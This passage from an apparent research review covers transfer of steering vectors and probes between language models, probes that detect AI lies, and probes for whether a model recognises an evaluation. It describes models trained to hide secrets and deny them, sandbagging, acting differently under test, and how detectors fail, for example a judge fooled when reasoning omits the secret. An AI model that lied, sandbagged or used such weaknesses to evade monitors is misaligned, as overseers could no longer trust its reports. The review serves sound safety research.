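| Danish | 42% | 65% | 14% |
| Greek | 85% | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 42% | 55% | 0% |

Over all 20 languages, the 9B model's own vectors succeeded 32% of the time and the converted ones 22%. In French and Italian, though, the converted vector worked and the 9B's own vector mostly failed, so a converted vector can outperform one made in the large model. In Greek, each model's own vector worked well but the converted one didn't, so the map must have lost the direction. Chen and colleagues fitted the map on OpenWebText, a mostly English collection, and conversion worked better for languages that appear there more often.

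A similar gap may explain their weak results in converting vectors for following formatting instructions on the chat models. They computed those vectors at the end of a templated prompt, but the text used to fit the map contained no template tokens. Bello and colleagues included conversations in their fitting text, and their converted refusal vector did work on chat models.

A probe trained on Pythia 70M and applied to converted activations from Pythia 160M was about as accurate as one trained on Pythia 160M itself. In both the Pythia and GPT-2 pairs, probes that used only a few dictionary features usually beat probes that used randomly chosen features after conversion, but they did poorly on code and language identification until Chen and colleagues retrained them.

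Maps can also convert a whole sparse autoencoder, though the result needs more training. The converted autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B left 42% of the variance unexplained, compared with 21% for the original on Gemma 2 2B. Training an autoencoder for Pythia 160M to explain about 90% of the variance took 30% to 50% less computation when it started from the converted Pythia 70M one. Fitting the map takes about 1% as much computation as training an autoencoder. The saving doesn't account for training the small model's autoencoder, which takes about two-thirds as much computation as training the large one, so the method helps only someone who already has the small autoencoder or wants both.

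To find out which features convert badly, Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences to keep the grammar but give them unrelated meanings. They called a feature structural if it fired on every version and semantic if it fired on only some. Structural features, such as one for the noun after "the", converted fairly consistently. Semantic features tended to convert either very well or very badly. This may be because the larger model uses its extra dimensions for more specific meanings, but structural features also fire more often, so losing them would increase the fitting error more.

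### Across model families

Maps can also connect models from different companies. Sadeghi and Becker fitted them between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, using only the activation at the end of each text. Converted probes for truthfulness and sentiment kept 81% to 91% of the advantage over guessing that the target model's own probes had. Steering vectors kept a smaller share than probes in 11 of 12 comparisons, though nine of the 12 were inconclusive under criteria set in advance.

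*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) used a single rotation to convert activations from an English model for use in a separately trained German one. The aim was to make the German model name a different capital city. The converted activations succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 98% for the German model's own activations and about 50% for random ones. Unconverted English activations sometimes had the opposite of the intended effect.

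*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, August 2026) reports much less encouraging results. AI agents ran the experiments and drafted the text. The study used a small neural network instead of an affine map, and tested four models with up to 7 billion parameters: Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini, Mistral 7B and FLAN-T5-base, an older model whose encoder reads text in both directions.

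In the first test, the network converted the source model's activation for one of 20 new questions. A conversion counted as correct if the target model's activation nearest to the result belonged to the same question. For the three pairs without FLAN-T5, 45% to 50% of conversions were correct, compared with 5% for guessing and 5% to 15% for an untrained network. With FLAN-T5 as the target, the network did no better than guessing.

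The second test checked whether a converted activation affects what the target model writes. Cárdenas Piepereit inserted the activation at a middle layer of the target, let the model write 25 tokens, and checked which of the 20 questions the text was closest to. The control repeated this with the activation for a different question.

| Source and target | Correct question | Control |
|---|---|---|
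| Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini | 7 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Qwen2-0.5B to Mistral 7B | 0 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| Phi-3-mini to Mistral 7B | 0 of 30 | 1 of 30 |

Only the first pair showed an effect, and it was barely significant (corrected p = 0.047). Even for that pair, the text was usually only related to the question. For example, after receiving the activation for "What is the square of 9?", Phi-3-mini wrote about the area of a triangle.

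Steering vectors may still transfer between families despite these failures. Replacing a whole activation at one token is a different and probably harder task than adding a direction, and the study tried only one layer of a Mistral model with its parameters rounded to four bits. But in the first test, the Mistral pairs had matched as well as the successful pair, so a good match between activations doesn't guarantee an effect on behaviour. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) similarly found that better alignment between two models did not mean that probes transferred better.

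### Representation geometry and scale in Pythia

Conversion would be less reliable if small and large models organised their activations differently. *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction* (Xu, May 2026) reported such a difference in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It tested whether the distances between a layer's activations reflect the directions the model uses to choose its next token. Models with activations of up to 1,024 numbers gradually lost this property in their late layers during training, while those with at least 2,048 kept it. In the small models, a few dominant directions hid the property, and removing those directions restored it.

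If this is right, the change happens in models smaller than the usual testbeds, since activations in Gemma-2B-IT already have 2,048 dimensions. That gives more reason to distrust results from Pythia 70M than from a two-billion-parameter model. The claim is also provisional, because Xu rewrote the paper in November with a new title and a different main finding. By contrast, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) emphasise similarity across sizes in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, where Pythia models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters went through the same three geometric phases during training.

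The November version of *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) found that some changes to the final activation barely move the token scores overall but strongly affect the choice between the most likely tokens. A map between models fitted to minimise squared error could miss such changes. That might help explain why the stitched Gemma model predicts text so poorly, but Xu tested only the final activation, not the middle layers where researchers usually fit maps.

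### The largest model tested

The largest target so far is Qwen3-235B-A22B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters for each token. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) steered it with a direction from Qwen3-1.7B, which is about 140 times smaller, to make it spend less time checking its own work.

Vitenko built the direction with a natural language autoencoder trained on Qwen3-1.7B, which provides at least one trial of that tool on a chat model of about two billion parameters. The autoencoder explained 63% of the variance on web and chat text but only 30% on reasoning. At 35 points in one solution where the model was about to express self-doubt, Vitenko edited the autoencoder's description to predict the next step of the solution instead. The direction is the average change these edits made to the rebuilt activation. The method adds it at paragraph breaks during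 reasoning.

The direction, converted with affine maps, reduced the number of tokens by 30% to 35% on 400 mathematics questions at all four model sizes tested. On competition problems, accuracy fell by 3 to 7 percentage points at every size. Vitenko had to fit a map and tune the steering strength for each larger model, and all the models came from one family. Conversion therefore worked across a very large difference in size for one behaviour, but it may not work for others, such as refusal or deception.

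### What a successful conversion proves

These studies fitted every map on activations from the target model, so researchers outside Anthropic and OpenAI cannot use one with experiments on Gemma 2 2B to predict what happens inside those companies' closed models. The companies could fit a map themselves, but they could also compute the vector directly in the large model. Conversion is mainly useful when the original labelled examples are private or no longer exist, or when one map can be reused for many vectors.

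Successful conversion is evidence that two models represent a concept in related ways. A matrix with 8.3 million adjustable numbers is flexible, but researchers fit it on general text without labels marking which examples are polite or harmful, so it can't succeed just by learning those labels. The evidence is strongest when the converted vector works clearly better than a converted random vector and has about the same effect as one made in the large model.

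A failed transfer is harder to interpret, as the Greek example shows. Both Gemma models had a direction that worked, but the map didn't match one to the other. Fitting the map on more varied text might have fixed this.

Even with a perfect fit, vectors converted from Gemma 2 2B can span at most 2,304 of the 3,584 dimensions in Gemma 2 9B. If the 9B represents something new in the other 1,280 dimensions, the converted vectors cannot reveal it.

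## Detecting lies with probes: models from two billion to a trillion parameters

Most steering experiments use models with no more than about 70 billion parameters, but researchers have tested lie detection on open models ranging from under a billion parameters to a trillion. A working detector could catch a model lying about its own misbehavior.

Most of this work defines a lie as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false. It is usually easy to check that a statement is false but much harder to check what a model believes, and a detector's score means little unless the model's beliefs have been checked too.

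### The Apollo probe

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, built the best-known lie probe in 2025 for Llama 3.3 70B. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, rebuilt it as follows:

1. Take simple factual statements and put each one after two different instructions, one to be honest and one to be deceptive.
2. Cut off the last five words of each statement, which leaves it unfinished.
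3. Record the activations at the last five remaining tokens, all from one layer.
4. Train a linear probe to tell the honest versions from the deceptive ones.

Apollo used layer 22 of 80 in Llama. A finished reply's score is the average of the probe's scores on its tokens.

Researchers set the threshold so that the probe flags 1% of replies to everyday requests from a public dataset called Alpaca.

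The honest and deceptive training examples contain the same statements and differ only in the instruction, so the probe may learn to detect the instruction to lie rather than the lie itself.

Apollo reported AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 for Llama. *Cross Dataset Transfer Evaluation of Deception Probes*, a blog post by an independent researcher, recalculated these from Apollo's published scores and got the same values. But another headline figure, the share of lies the probe caught in a role-playing test, was wrong. Apollo's code set the threshold on the scores of individual tokens, pooled across all the everyday replies, instead of on each reply's average. When Cooney and colleagues corrected this, the share dropped from 96% to 73.2%, while the AUROCs stayed the same.

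### Thirty-one models and four detectors

Nearly all the early evidence came from Llama 3.3 70B or weaker models. Researchers at Anthropic had found that probes like Apollo's did poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku, but one model wasn't enough to show whether greater capability was the reason. Cooney and colleagues therefore tested 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters.

Their main test, Varied Deception, uses trivia questions. Each question appears twice, after two different system prompts (standing instructions that come before the conversation). One encourages honesty, and the other leads the model to lie through pressure, role-play or a direct order. They kept a question only if the model answered it correctly under a neutral prompt, which they took as evidence that it knew the truth. The test has about 5,000 examples, with 64 system prompts that encourage honesty and 64 that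 lead the model to lie. Half of the prompts that lead to lying also tell the model to stick to its story if challenged.

The Apollo probe was one of four detectors. Another probe, called Did-You-Lie, reads the activation where the model answers yes or no to a question about whether it lied in its last message. Its training examples include lies the model then admits and lies it then denies, so the probe cannot rely on the answer alone.

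Unrelated Questions, an older method, asks the model 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the lie and looks for a pattern in how strongly the model leans toward "yes" on each. It doesn't use activations. The last detector is a judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the reply and the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) but not the system prompt. The judge rates its confidence that the model lied from 0 to 10, and a score of 8 or more counts as a detection.

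Cooney and colleagues trained the other three detectors separately for each model, so the experiment tests whether each method carries over, not whether a particular trained probe does.

All four detectors did better on more capable models. Their balanced accuracy correlated with the model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a measure of general ability, with rank correlations from 0.41 to 0.71. The table gives balanced accuracies for nine of the models, including the smallest, Gemma 4 E2B.

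| Model | Capability index | Apollo | Did-You-Lie | Unrelated Questions | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 15 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 19 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 31 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 39 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 14 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 27 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
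| Llama 3.3 70B | 14 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| GLM 5.1 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.98 |

A model's size alone predicts little about how well these probes detect its lies. Kimi K2.6 has about 200 times as many parameters as Gemma 4 E2B, even counting E2B's lookup tables, but the Apollo probe does only slightly better on it, and Did-You-Lie and Unrelated Questions do slightly worse. Scores can also differ widely between models of similar size. The Apollo probe scores 0.64 on Qwen 3 4B and 0.89 on the newer Qwen 3.5 4B.

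The results are mixed even within one generation. In Gemma 4, the Apollo score rises with each increase in model size, while Did-You-Lie does worst on the largest model. In Qwen 3, the Apollo score rises from 0.64 at 4B to 0.87 at 14B, then drops to 0.74 at 32B.

The judge's scores correlate with capability partly for a different reason. The judge scored between 0.52 and 0.60 on Llama 3.3 70B and the Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 models, which answer without first writing out their reasoning, and at least 0.74 on every other model. The low-scoring group is near the bottom of the capability index, so the judge may do better on capable models largely because it can read their reasoning.

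In their summary of *Did you lie?* on the forum LessWrong, Cooney and colleagues highlight Kimi K2.6, where the best single-layer detector reached a balanced accuracy of 0.84. The paper cites 0.91 on GLM 5.1. Cooney and colleagues consider neither score good enough for confident claims about what a model believes. With a balanced accuracy of 0.84, a probe that flagged only 1% of honest replies would miss 31% of the lies.

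Some of the labels may also be wrong. A model told to play a character might sincerely adopt the character's beliefs for a while. Its false answer then wouldn't be a lie by this definition. Cooney and colleagues therefore recommend Varied Deception mainly for comparing detectors with each other.

### Does the model know the truth?

Other studies disagree sharply about how well probes work on the smallest models. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) trained probes at the middle layer of Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion. AUROC tended to rise with size but was above 0.98 in every model, so there was little room to improve. With the threshold set to catch 90% of lies, the probes flagged less than 3% of truthful replies in all models with more than a billion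 parameters.

Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (*Caught in the Act*, 2025) asked Qwen 2.5 models to argue for right and wrong answers to exam questions, and trained probes to tell the arguments apart. The probes did no better than guessing on models with 1.5 billion parameters. Their accuracy was 70% to 80% on the 7B and 14B models, and more than 90% on a 7B version that DeepSeek had trained to reason.

The likely explanation is that the tasks require different knowledge. In the dataset used by Hollinsworth and colleagues, the system prompt states the facts and a prewritten reply reports or misrepresents them, so even a tiny model can compare the two. The exam questions cover subjects such as nutrition and US foreign policy, and the model must have learned the answers in training. If a 1.5B model hasn't learned which answer is right, its activations can't show that it is arguing for the wrong one.

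A lie probe may therefore fail on a very small model only because the model lacks the relevant knowledge. Cooney and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by dropping questions that a model gets wrong under a neutral prompt. Small models also produce deceptive arguments less reliably. When Boxo and colleagues checked the arguments, 66.5% of those from the 1.5B model counted as deceptive, compared with 79.2% of those from the 14B model.

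In the same study, Boxo and colleagues tried to count the directions related to deception. They trained a probe, removed its direction from the activations and trained another, repeating this until accuracy fell to chance. This took about 20 rounds in the 3B model and nearly 100 in the 14B. As with refusal, longer activations may explain part of the difference.

### Lies trained into 27-billion-parameter models

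Prompted lies are convenient to test, but a model that has acquired a hidden aim in training and conceals it is more worrying. Researchers imitate this with model organisms, which are models they deliberately train to have some flaw. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of model organisms and found little evidence that most of them were lying. For example, a model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may say it by reflex.

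Many of these model organisms are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, which often gives false reports about itself even without special training. The ordinary chat model falsely confessed in three of its answers to 11 yes-or-no questions about whether it secretly underperformed on tests. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B falsely confessed in six, and Gemma 3 27B in none.

Cooney and colleagues trained 13 organisms of their own from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Some assume the user is a woman, or a man, but claim not to know the user's gender. Others make deliberate mistakes on mathematics questions asked in English, invent citations when discussing AI safety, or slip self-praise into their answers. To make each organism, they described the secret in a system prompt, collected the model's reasoning and replies on about 2,000 questions, and had GPT-5.5 make small corrections. They then removed the system prompt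 and trained the model on the corrected text.

To check that the organisms held the beliefs they denied, the researchers kept only outputs whose reasoning clearly showed the belief. But a model can also learn to recite a belief in its reasoning, so the researchers tried unfamiliar tasks where the belief mattered only indirectly. For example, to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, a model may have to choose a masculine or feminine form for the speaker. On these tasks, the gender organisms acted on the trained belief 60% of the time when built from Qwen 3.5 and 78% when built from Qwen 3.6. On 94% of new questions, the mathematics organisms reasoned about underperforming.

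The final test used direct questions about each organism's secret, along with similar questions that the organism had no reason to lie about, such as whether it knew the user's age. The table compares median scores on these trained lies with scores on prompted lies in the original models.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
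| Apollo | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated Questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy fell almost to chance, but its AUROC was as high as Did-You-Lie's. The Apollo probe still tended to rank lies above honest replies, but the threshold set on everyday requests separated them poorly. Someone with labelled examples of trained lies could reset the threshold, but an auditor looking for an unknown secret wouldn't have any.

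The prompted and trained lies differed in topic as well as origin. To separate these effects, Cooney and colleagues gave the ordinary Qwen 3.5 27B the gender secret in a system prompt instead of training the model to keep it. The Apollo and Unrelated Questions probes still scored about 0.5. They had been trained on examples about scientific and other general facts, and they failed when the model denied knowing something about the user, whether it was prompted or trained to do so. Did-You-Lie scored 0.85 on the prompted secret, so fine-tuning itself seems to be the problem for that probe.

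The judge scored 0.82 on trained lies, far better than the other detectors, but the experiment's design favoured it. Cooney and colleagues had trained the organisms to state their secrets in their reasoning, and had dropped the cases where they didn't. The test therefore excluded models that might have fooled the judge by keeping their secrets out of their reasoning. This bias is hard to avoid, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection.

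### Lying or disobeying?

Lie probes can also learn to detect something that merely accompanies lying in their training data. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes for this problem on Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B.

One of their tests sets a correct answer that breaks an instruction against a wrong answer that follows it. The model has to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, 13, appears in round brackets, while the wrong answer, 11, appears in square brackets. On Llama, the Apollo probe had an AUROC of 0.17 and Did-You-Lie had 0.14, so both usually scored the correct answer as more deceptive than the wrong one. Nearly all the other probes also had AUROCs below 0.5. Chat models are trained both to be honest and to follow instructions, so a probe meant to detect dishonesty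 can easily detect disobedience instead.

Another test had the models play characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther and an astronomer who thinks the Sun circles the Earth. The true answers came from the same models acting as ordinary assistants. When each answer followed its original system prompt, Apollo had an AUROC of 0.86 on Llama and Did-You-Lie had 0.90. When both answers followed the character's prompt, the scores fell to 0.44 and 0.33, so much of the original success must have come from the difference between the prompts.

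It is debatable whether a model playing a flat-earther is lying. Von Klinski and colleagues count its answers as lies because they contradict what the model says by default, and because a user could be misled either way. Someone who disagrees could see the low scores as correct. That argument doesn't apply to the arithmetic test, where the model isn't playing a character.

Von Klinski and colleagues trained a better probe by adding examples in which the instructions demand a wrong answer. It kept an AUROC of at least 0.90 in both versions of the role-play test on all three models. It probably still has weaknesses, because a probe can do well on several tests and fail another. On Gemma 4 31B, the Did-You-Lie probe was almost perfect on the arithmetic test and two similar ones, but scored only 0.17 when both answers followed the character's prompt. The team concludes that other misleading cues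 remain to be found.

### An apparent decline with size in Gemma 3

Narrow training data can also create a false trend across model sizes. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), Kumar trained probes on the Gemma 3 chat models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 at every size on text like their training data.

Kumar then changed the style to pirate talk, Shakespearean English, slang, sarcasm and four others. Papernotes' *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), a summary of the study, gives average AUROCs in these styles of 0.759 for the 4B model and 0.485 for the 27B. On these figures alone, deception would seem harder to detect in larger models.

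But when Kumar added four of the styles to the training data and tested on the other four, AUROC rose to 0.979 at 4B and 0.983 at 27B. The larger model's activations already contained the signal, but the first probe had relied on cues that changed with the style. Kumar concludes that the decline came from the training data, which seems right, although Kumar retrained the probe at only two of the four sizes.

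The study is less convincing as evidence that the probes detect lying. According to Papernotes, 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive in one of the study's main datasets might not be deceptive, because the model sometimes answered correctly even though the prompt told it to lie. A probe with a nearly perfect AUROC on such labels is probably detecting the instruction to lie.

### From one type of lie to another

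The most direct evidence on small models comes from *Cross Dataset Transfer Evaluation of Deception Probes*, which trained probes like Apollo's on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. It used three of Apollo's datasets, on role-playing, insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately performing badly). Average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 on new examples from the dataset used for training, but 0.468 on the other two datasets.

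Probes trained on role-playing scored much worse than chance on sandbagging, at 0.186 in Gemma 2 2B, 0.273 in Gemma 2 9B and 0.157 in Llama 3.1 8B. They were consistently wrong, so reversing their scores would have made them useful, but nobody could know to do that without labelled examples of sandbagging.

Llama 3.3 70B wrote all the replies, so the small models were processing another model's lies. The datasets also differ in format, with free-text replies for role-playing and multiple-choice answers for sandbagging. Within the sandbagging dataset, even the 1B model's probe had an AUROC of at least 0.99, which suggests that something simpler than deception distinguishes the deceptive answers from the honest ones.

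Other groups report similar problems. According to EleutherAI's *Aletheia Retrospective*, all five linear probes tested gave reversed results on at least one unfamiliar dataset. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* suggests a reason: the directions a probe relies on most appear to encode surface features of its training set, while the directions that transfer are more abstract.

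Linear probes are very simple classifiers, but more powerful detectors can also generalise poorly. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, work done at Anthropic, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to say whether a reply was a lie. They trained each detector on half of the lie types and tested it on the rest. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types in the training data but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, hardly better than asking the model without fine-tuning. Detectors trained on other types of lie could barely detect sandbagging. Transfer worked best between lies that looked alike, such as two in which the model pretended to lack an ability.

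Hopkins and colleagues suggest that some of these lies may leave nothing for a probe to detect. In one setting, the model picks a wrong answer marked with a star, then gives a plausible reason that doesn't mention the star. If the part of the model that writes the explanation has no information about the star's influence, the model is making up a reason rather than hiding the real one. Their labels were also uncertain, and a review by GPT-5 changed about a quarter of them.

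Simply asking a model whether a reply was a lie worked much better with larger models. Small models performed near chance, Gemma 3 27B had AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.80, and Qwen 3 235B reached 0.98 to 0.99. A researcher who tested only a small model would have wrongly concluded that the method doesn't work.

### Predicting a large model's results from a small one

A researcher who can read prompted lies from the activations of Gemma 4 E2B can expect a similar signal in much larger models. The Apollo and Did-You-Lie probes beat guessing on every model that Cooney and colleagues tested with Varied Deception. The probes' accuracy is much harder to predict than whether they will find a signal. The Apollo probe's score ranged from 0.64 to 0.95, and the lowest and highest scores both came from models with fewer than 35 billion parameters.

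Robustness has to be measured on the large model itself. In Kumar's experiment, the 4B probe did worse on the unusual styles but was still useful, while the same training data produced a probe that was useless on them at 27B.

Probe failures in small models are still useful warnings about larger ones. Probes confused different types of lie in Gemma 2 2B, and detectors had related problems in Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. If a new probe fails on a 2B model when the topic or format changes, it probably needs better training data before anyone tries it on a larger model.

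There is no evidence yet from small models about trained deception, because all 13 verified model organisms have 27 billion parameters. Training one with 2 billion would take little compute, but a model that small might not conceal information consistently. Even at 27 billion, Cooney and colleagues had to drop one planned organism because it didn't lie reliably enough. A frontier model might instead recognise the test and lie in a way that is easier to detect than usual.

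## Recognising an evaluation: a scaling law and its challenges

If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, safety tests will make it look safer than it is. In probing studies, evaluation awareness means a model's internal distinction between test prompts and ordinary use. A model can make this distinction without acting on it. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for frontier models, distinguishes between a model's capability to tell tests from real use and its propensity to consider whether it is being tested and act on the answer.

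In September 2025, a paper reported that evaluation awareness grows with model size according to a power law. If so, researchers could measure it in a few small models and forecast it in larger ones. Later studies found model families that don't follow the trend and raised doubts about what the paper's probes detect.

### A probe on Llama 3.3 70B

The method comes from *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025). Its main training set pairs questions, such as whether the model knows it is being evaluated, with both a "yes" and a "no" answer. The probe is a direction, calculated as the difference between the mean activations at the two kinds of answer. A new prompt's score is the average projection of its token activations onto this direction.

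Nguyen and colleagues tested the probe on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), half from tests and half from ordinary use. Its best AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B was 0.816, at layer 23 of 80. Prompt length alone gave 0.584 and the number of special characters gave 0.598, so the probe wasn't relying only on those. But they chose the layer by its score on these same prompts, so the result looks somewhat better than it would on new ones.

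In three datasets from deception research, the probe classified 81% to 100% of the prompts as test-like, and in a fourth it classified 37% that way. If the probe is right, the model represents many scenarios from deception research as artificial.

The probe's direction had little effect on behaviour. When Nguyen and colleagues told the model to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge, accuracy fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with the probe recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while a sentence about deployment in the prompt recovered 83%.

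### The power-law paper

In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), Chaudhary, Su and colleagues applied this method to chat models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They used the same yes-no questions and SAD prompts, and computed a probe at every layer.

Each model's awareness score was the largest value of |AUROC − 0.5| at any layer, so a probe that ranked the prompts backwards counted as much as one that ranked them correctly. Choosing the best layer also slightly favours deep models, which have more layers to choose from. With 200 prompts of each kind, a probe whose output is unrelated to the labels typically has an AUROC about 0.03 from 0.5, and the largest difference among 80 such probes would be greater.

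Chaudhary and colleagues report "a clear power-law scaling" but give no formula, exponent or measure of fit. Their evidence is a scatter plot with a smoothed trend line. They also count 15 models but name only ten in the four families they analysed: five from Gemma 3, two from Microsoft's Phi-3, two from Llama 3.1 and one from GPT-OSS. The rest may be Qwen 2.5 models, which they left out of the main analysis.

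They excluded Qwen partly because earlier work had found that Qwen models had seen some benchmarks in training, and partly because the small Qwen models scored unusually high compared with the other families. Excluding a family because it breaks the pattern makes the pattern look more general than it is. Gemma 3 27B also departed from the trend. The only larger model they name in the four families is Llama 3.1 70B.

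### What a power law would predict

A power law has the form:

y = a × N^b

Here N is the number of parameters in billions and y is the awareness score. Every tenfold increase in N multiplies y by the same factor, 10^b. Scores from two small models are enough to determine a and b, and the formula then gives a value of y for any larger model.

Since Chaudhary and colleagues give no values for a and b, an example needs numbers from elsewhere. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, built probes in the same way. On SAD prompts, the Gemma 3 chat models with 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters had AUROCs of 0.680, 0.755 and 0.810, which are 0.180, 0.255 and 0.310 above chance. A power law through the first and last of these is:

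y = 0.18 × N^0.22

It gives 0.244 for the 4B model, close to the measured 0.255. It predicts an AUROC of about 0.87 for a 27B model and about 0.96 for a 70B model.

Chaudhary and colleagues found that the next model in the family, Gemma 3 27B, broke the trend, so testing only these three models could make the formula look more reliable than it is. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.816 where the formula gives 0.96, though it is from another family. The base versions of the three small Gemma models don't follow the curve either, with scores of 0.761, 0.773 and 0.696.

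Beyond about 100 billion parameters, the formula gives an AUROC above 1, which is impossible. Any rising power law for AUROC must eventually exceed this limit. A law for a probe's errors avoids the problem, because errors can keep shrinking without reaching zero. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) gives an explicit law that can be written in terms of error. This law multiplies the number of labelled examples by the square root of model size, which implies that a model four times as large needs half as many labels to reach the same error.

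### Trends within a family

*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) challenges the trend most directly. Manek tested more sizes per family, including Qwen. The last column of the table shows how often each model was right when simply asked whether a prompt came from an evaluation or from deployment.

| Model | Best AUROC | Relative depth of best layer | Accuracy when asked |
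|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.33 | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.96 | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.56 | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.02 | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.03 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.89 | 77% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.98 | 61% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.30 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.38 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.43 | 52% |

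In Gemma 2, both measures fall as the models grow. In Qwen, AUROC rises, drops and then partly recovers. A Llama model with one billion parameters has the highest AUROC, above the 0.816 that Nguyen and colleagues found in a Llama model 70 times larger.

Manek also checked whether the models had memorised the test. Given the first 60% of a SAD question, none of them continued it in words close to the original, and Qwen did no better than the other families. Memorisation of these questions is therefore unlikely to explain the Qwen results, though the models' training data may still have included text about AI evaluations in general.

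These counterexamples refute a law that is supposed to hold across model families, but Manek's results don't establish a downward trend either. With 200 prompts of each kind, an AUROC near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.026, so some of the smaller differences could be noise. Nayan and colleagues also found a slight rise for Gemma 2 instead of a fall, with 0.687 for the 2B chat model and 0.707 for the 9B. They did confirm the high score of Llama 3.2 1B, at 0.860.

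The other main finding is that the best layer moves from late in small models to early in large ones. This shift appears in Qwen and, with only three sizes, in Gemma 2, but not in the two Llama models. Chaudhary and colleagues had similarly found the best probes at layer 2 in Qwen 2.5 32B and layer 3 in Gemma 3 27B. The details are uncertain, since Nayan and colleagues found the best layer of Gemma 2 9B near the start of the network, while Manek found it near the end.

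The best probe on Qwen 14B may be separating the two halves of SAD by their words alone. By the paper's numbering, it reads the input to the first layer, where each activation is just the embedding of one token and carries no information about the surrounding text. Averaged over a prompt, the probe's score is a weighted count of the prompt's words, which can't show that the model has recognised a test. A difference in wording seems a more likely explanation than Manek's cautious suggestion that large models may represent a prompt's context earlier and more abstractly.

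The direction of the scores is also strange. Manek computed the probe as evaluation minus deployment, but counted deployment prompts as the positive class. An AUROC above 0.5 therefore means deployment prompts scored higher along the "evaluation" direction. Manek warns against interpreting the sign, because the probe comes from activations at the answer but the score averages over the whole prompt. The probe separates the two sets of prompts, but it is unclear which difference between them it detects.

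### Recognising a test or its format

Test prompts often look different from ordinary requests, with lettered options or a fixed layout. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated format from purpose in Llama 3.1 8B with four sets of prompts:

- exam questions from standard benchmarks
- opening lines of dialogues from a reasoning test, which look like casual conversation
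- real user requests to a chatbot
- the same kind of user requests, rewritten by a language model as benchmark questions

Devbunova trained a standard probe on the first and third sets, where format and purpose go together, and matched the lengths of their prompts so that the probe couldn't use length. A second probe was trained on all four sets. The table shows how often each probe, at layer 24, classified prompts as evaluation.

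| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four sets |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual lines from a test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests in exam format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's output tracked the prompt's format almost perfectly, whatever the prompt's purpose. Rewriting user requests in a formal academic tone, without the exam layout, had almost no effect on the output.

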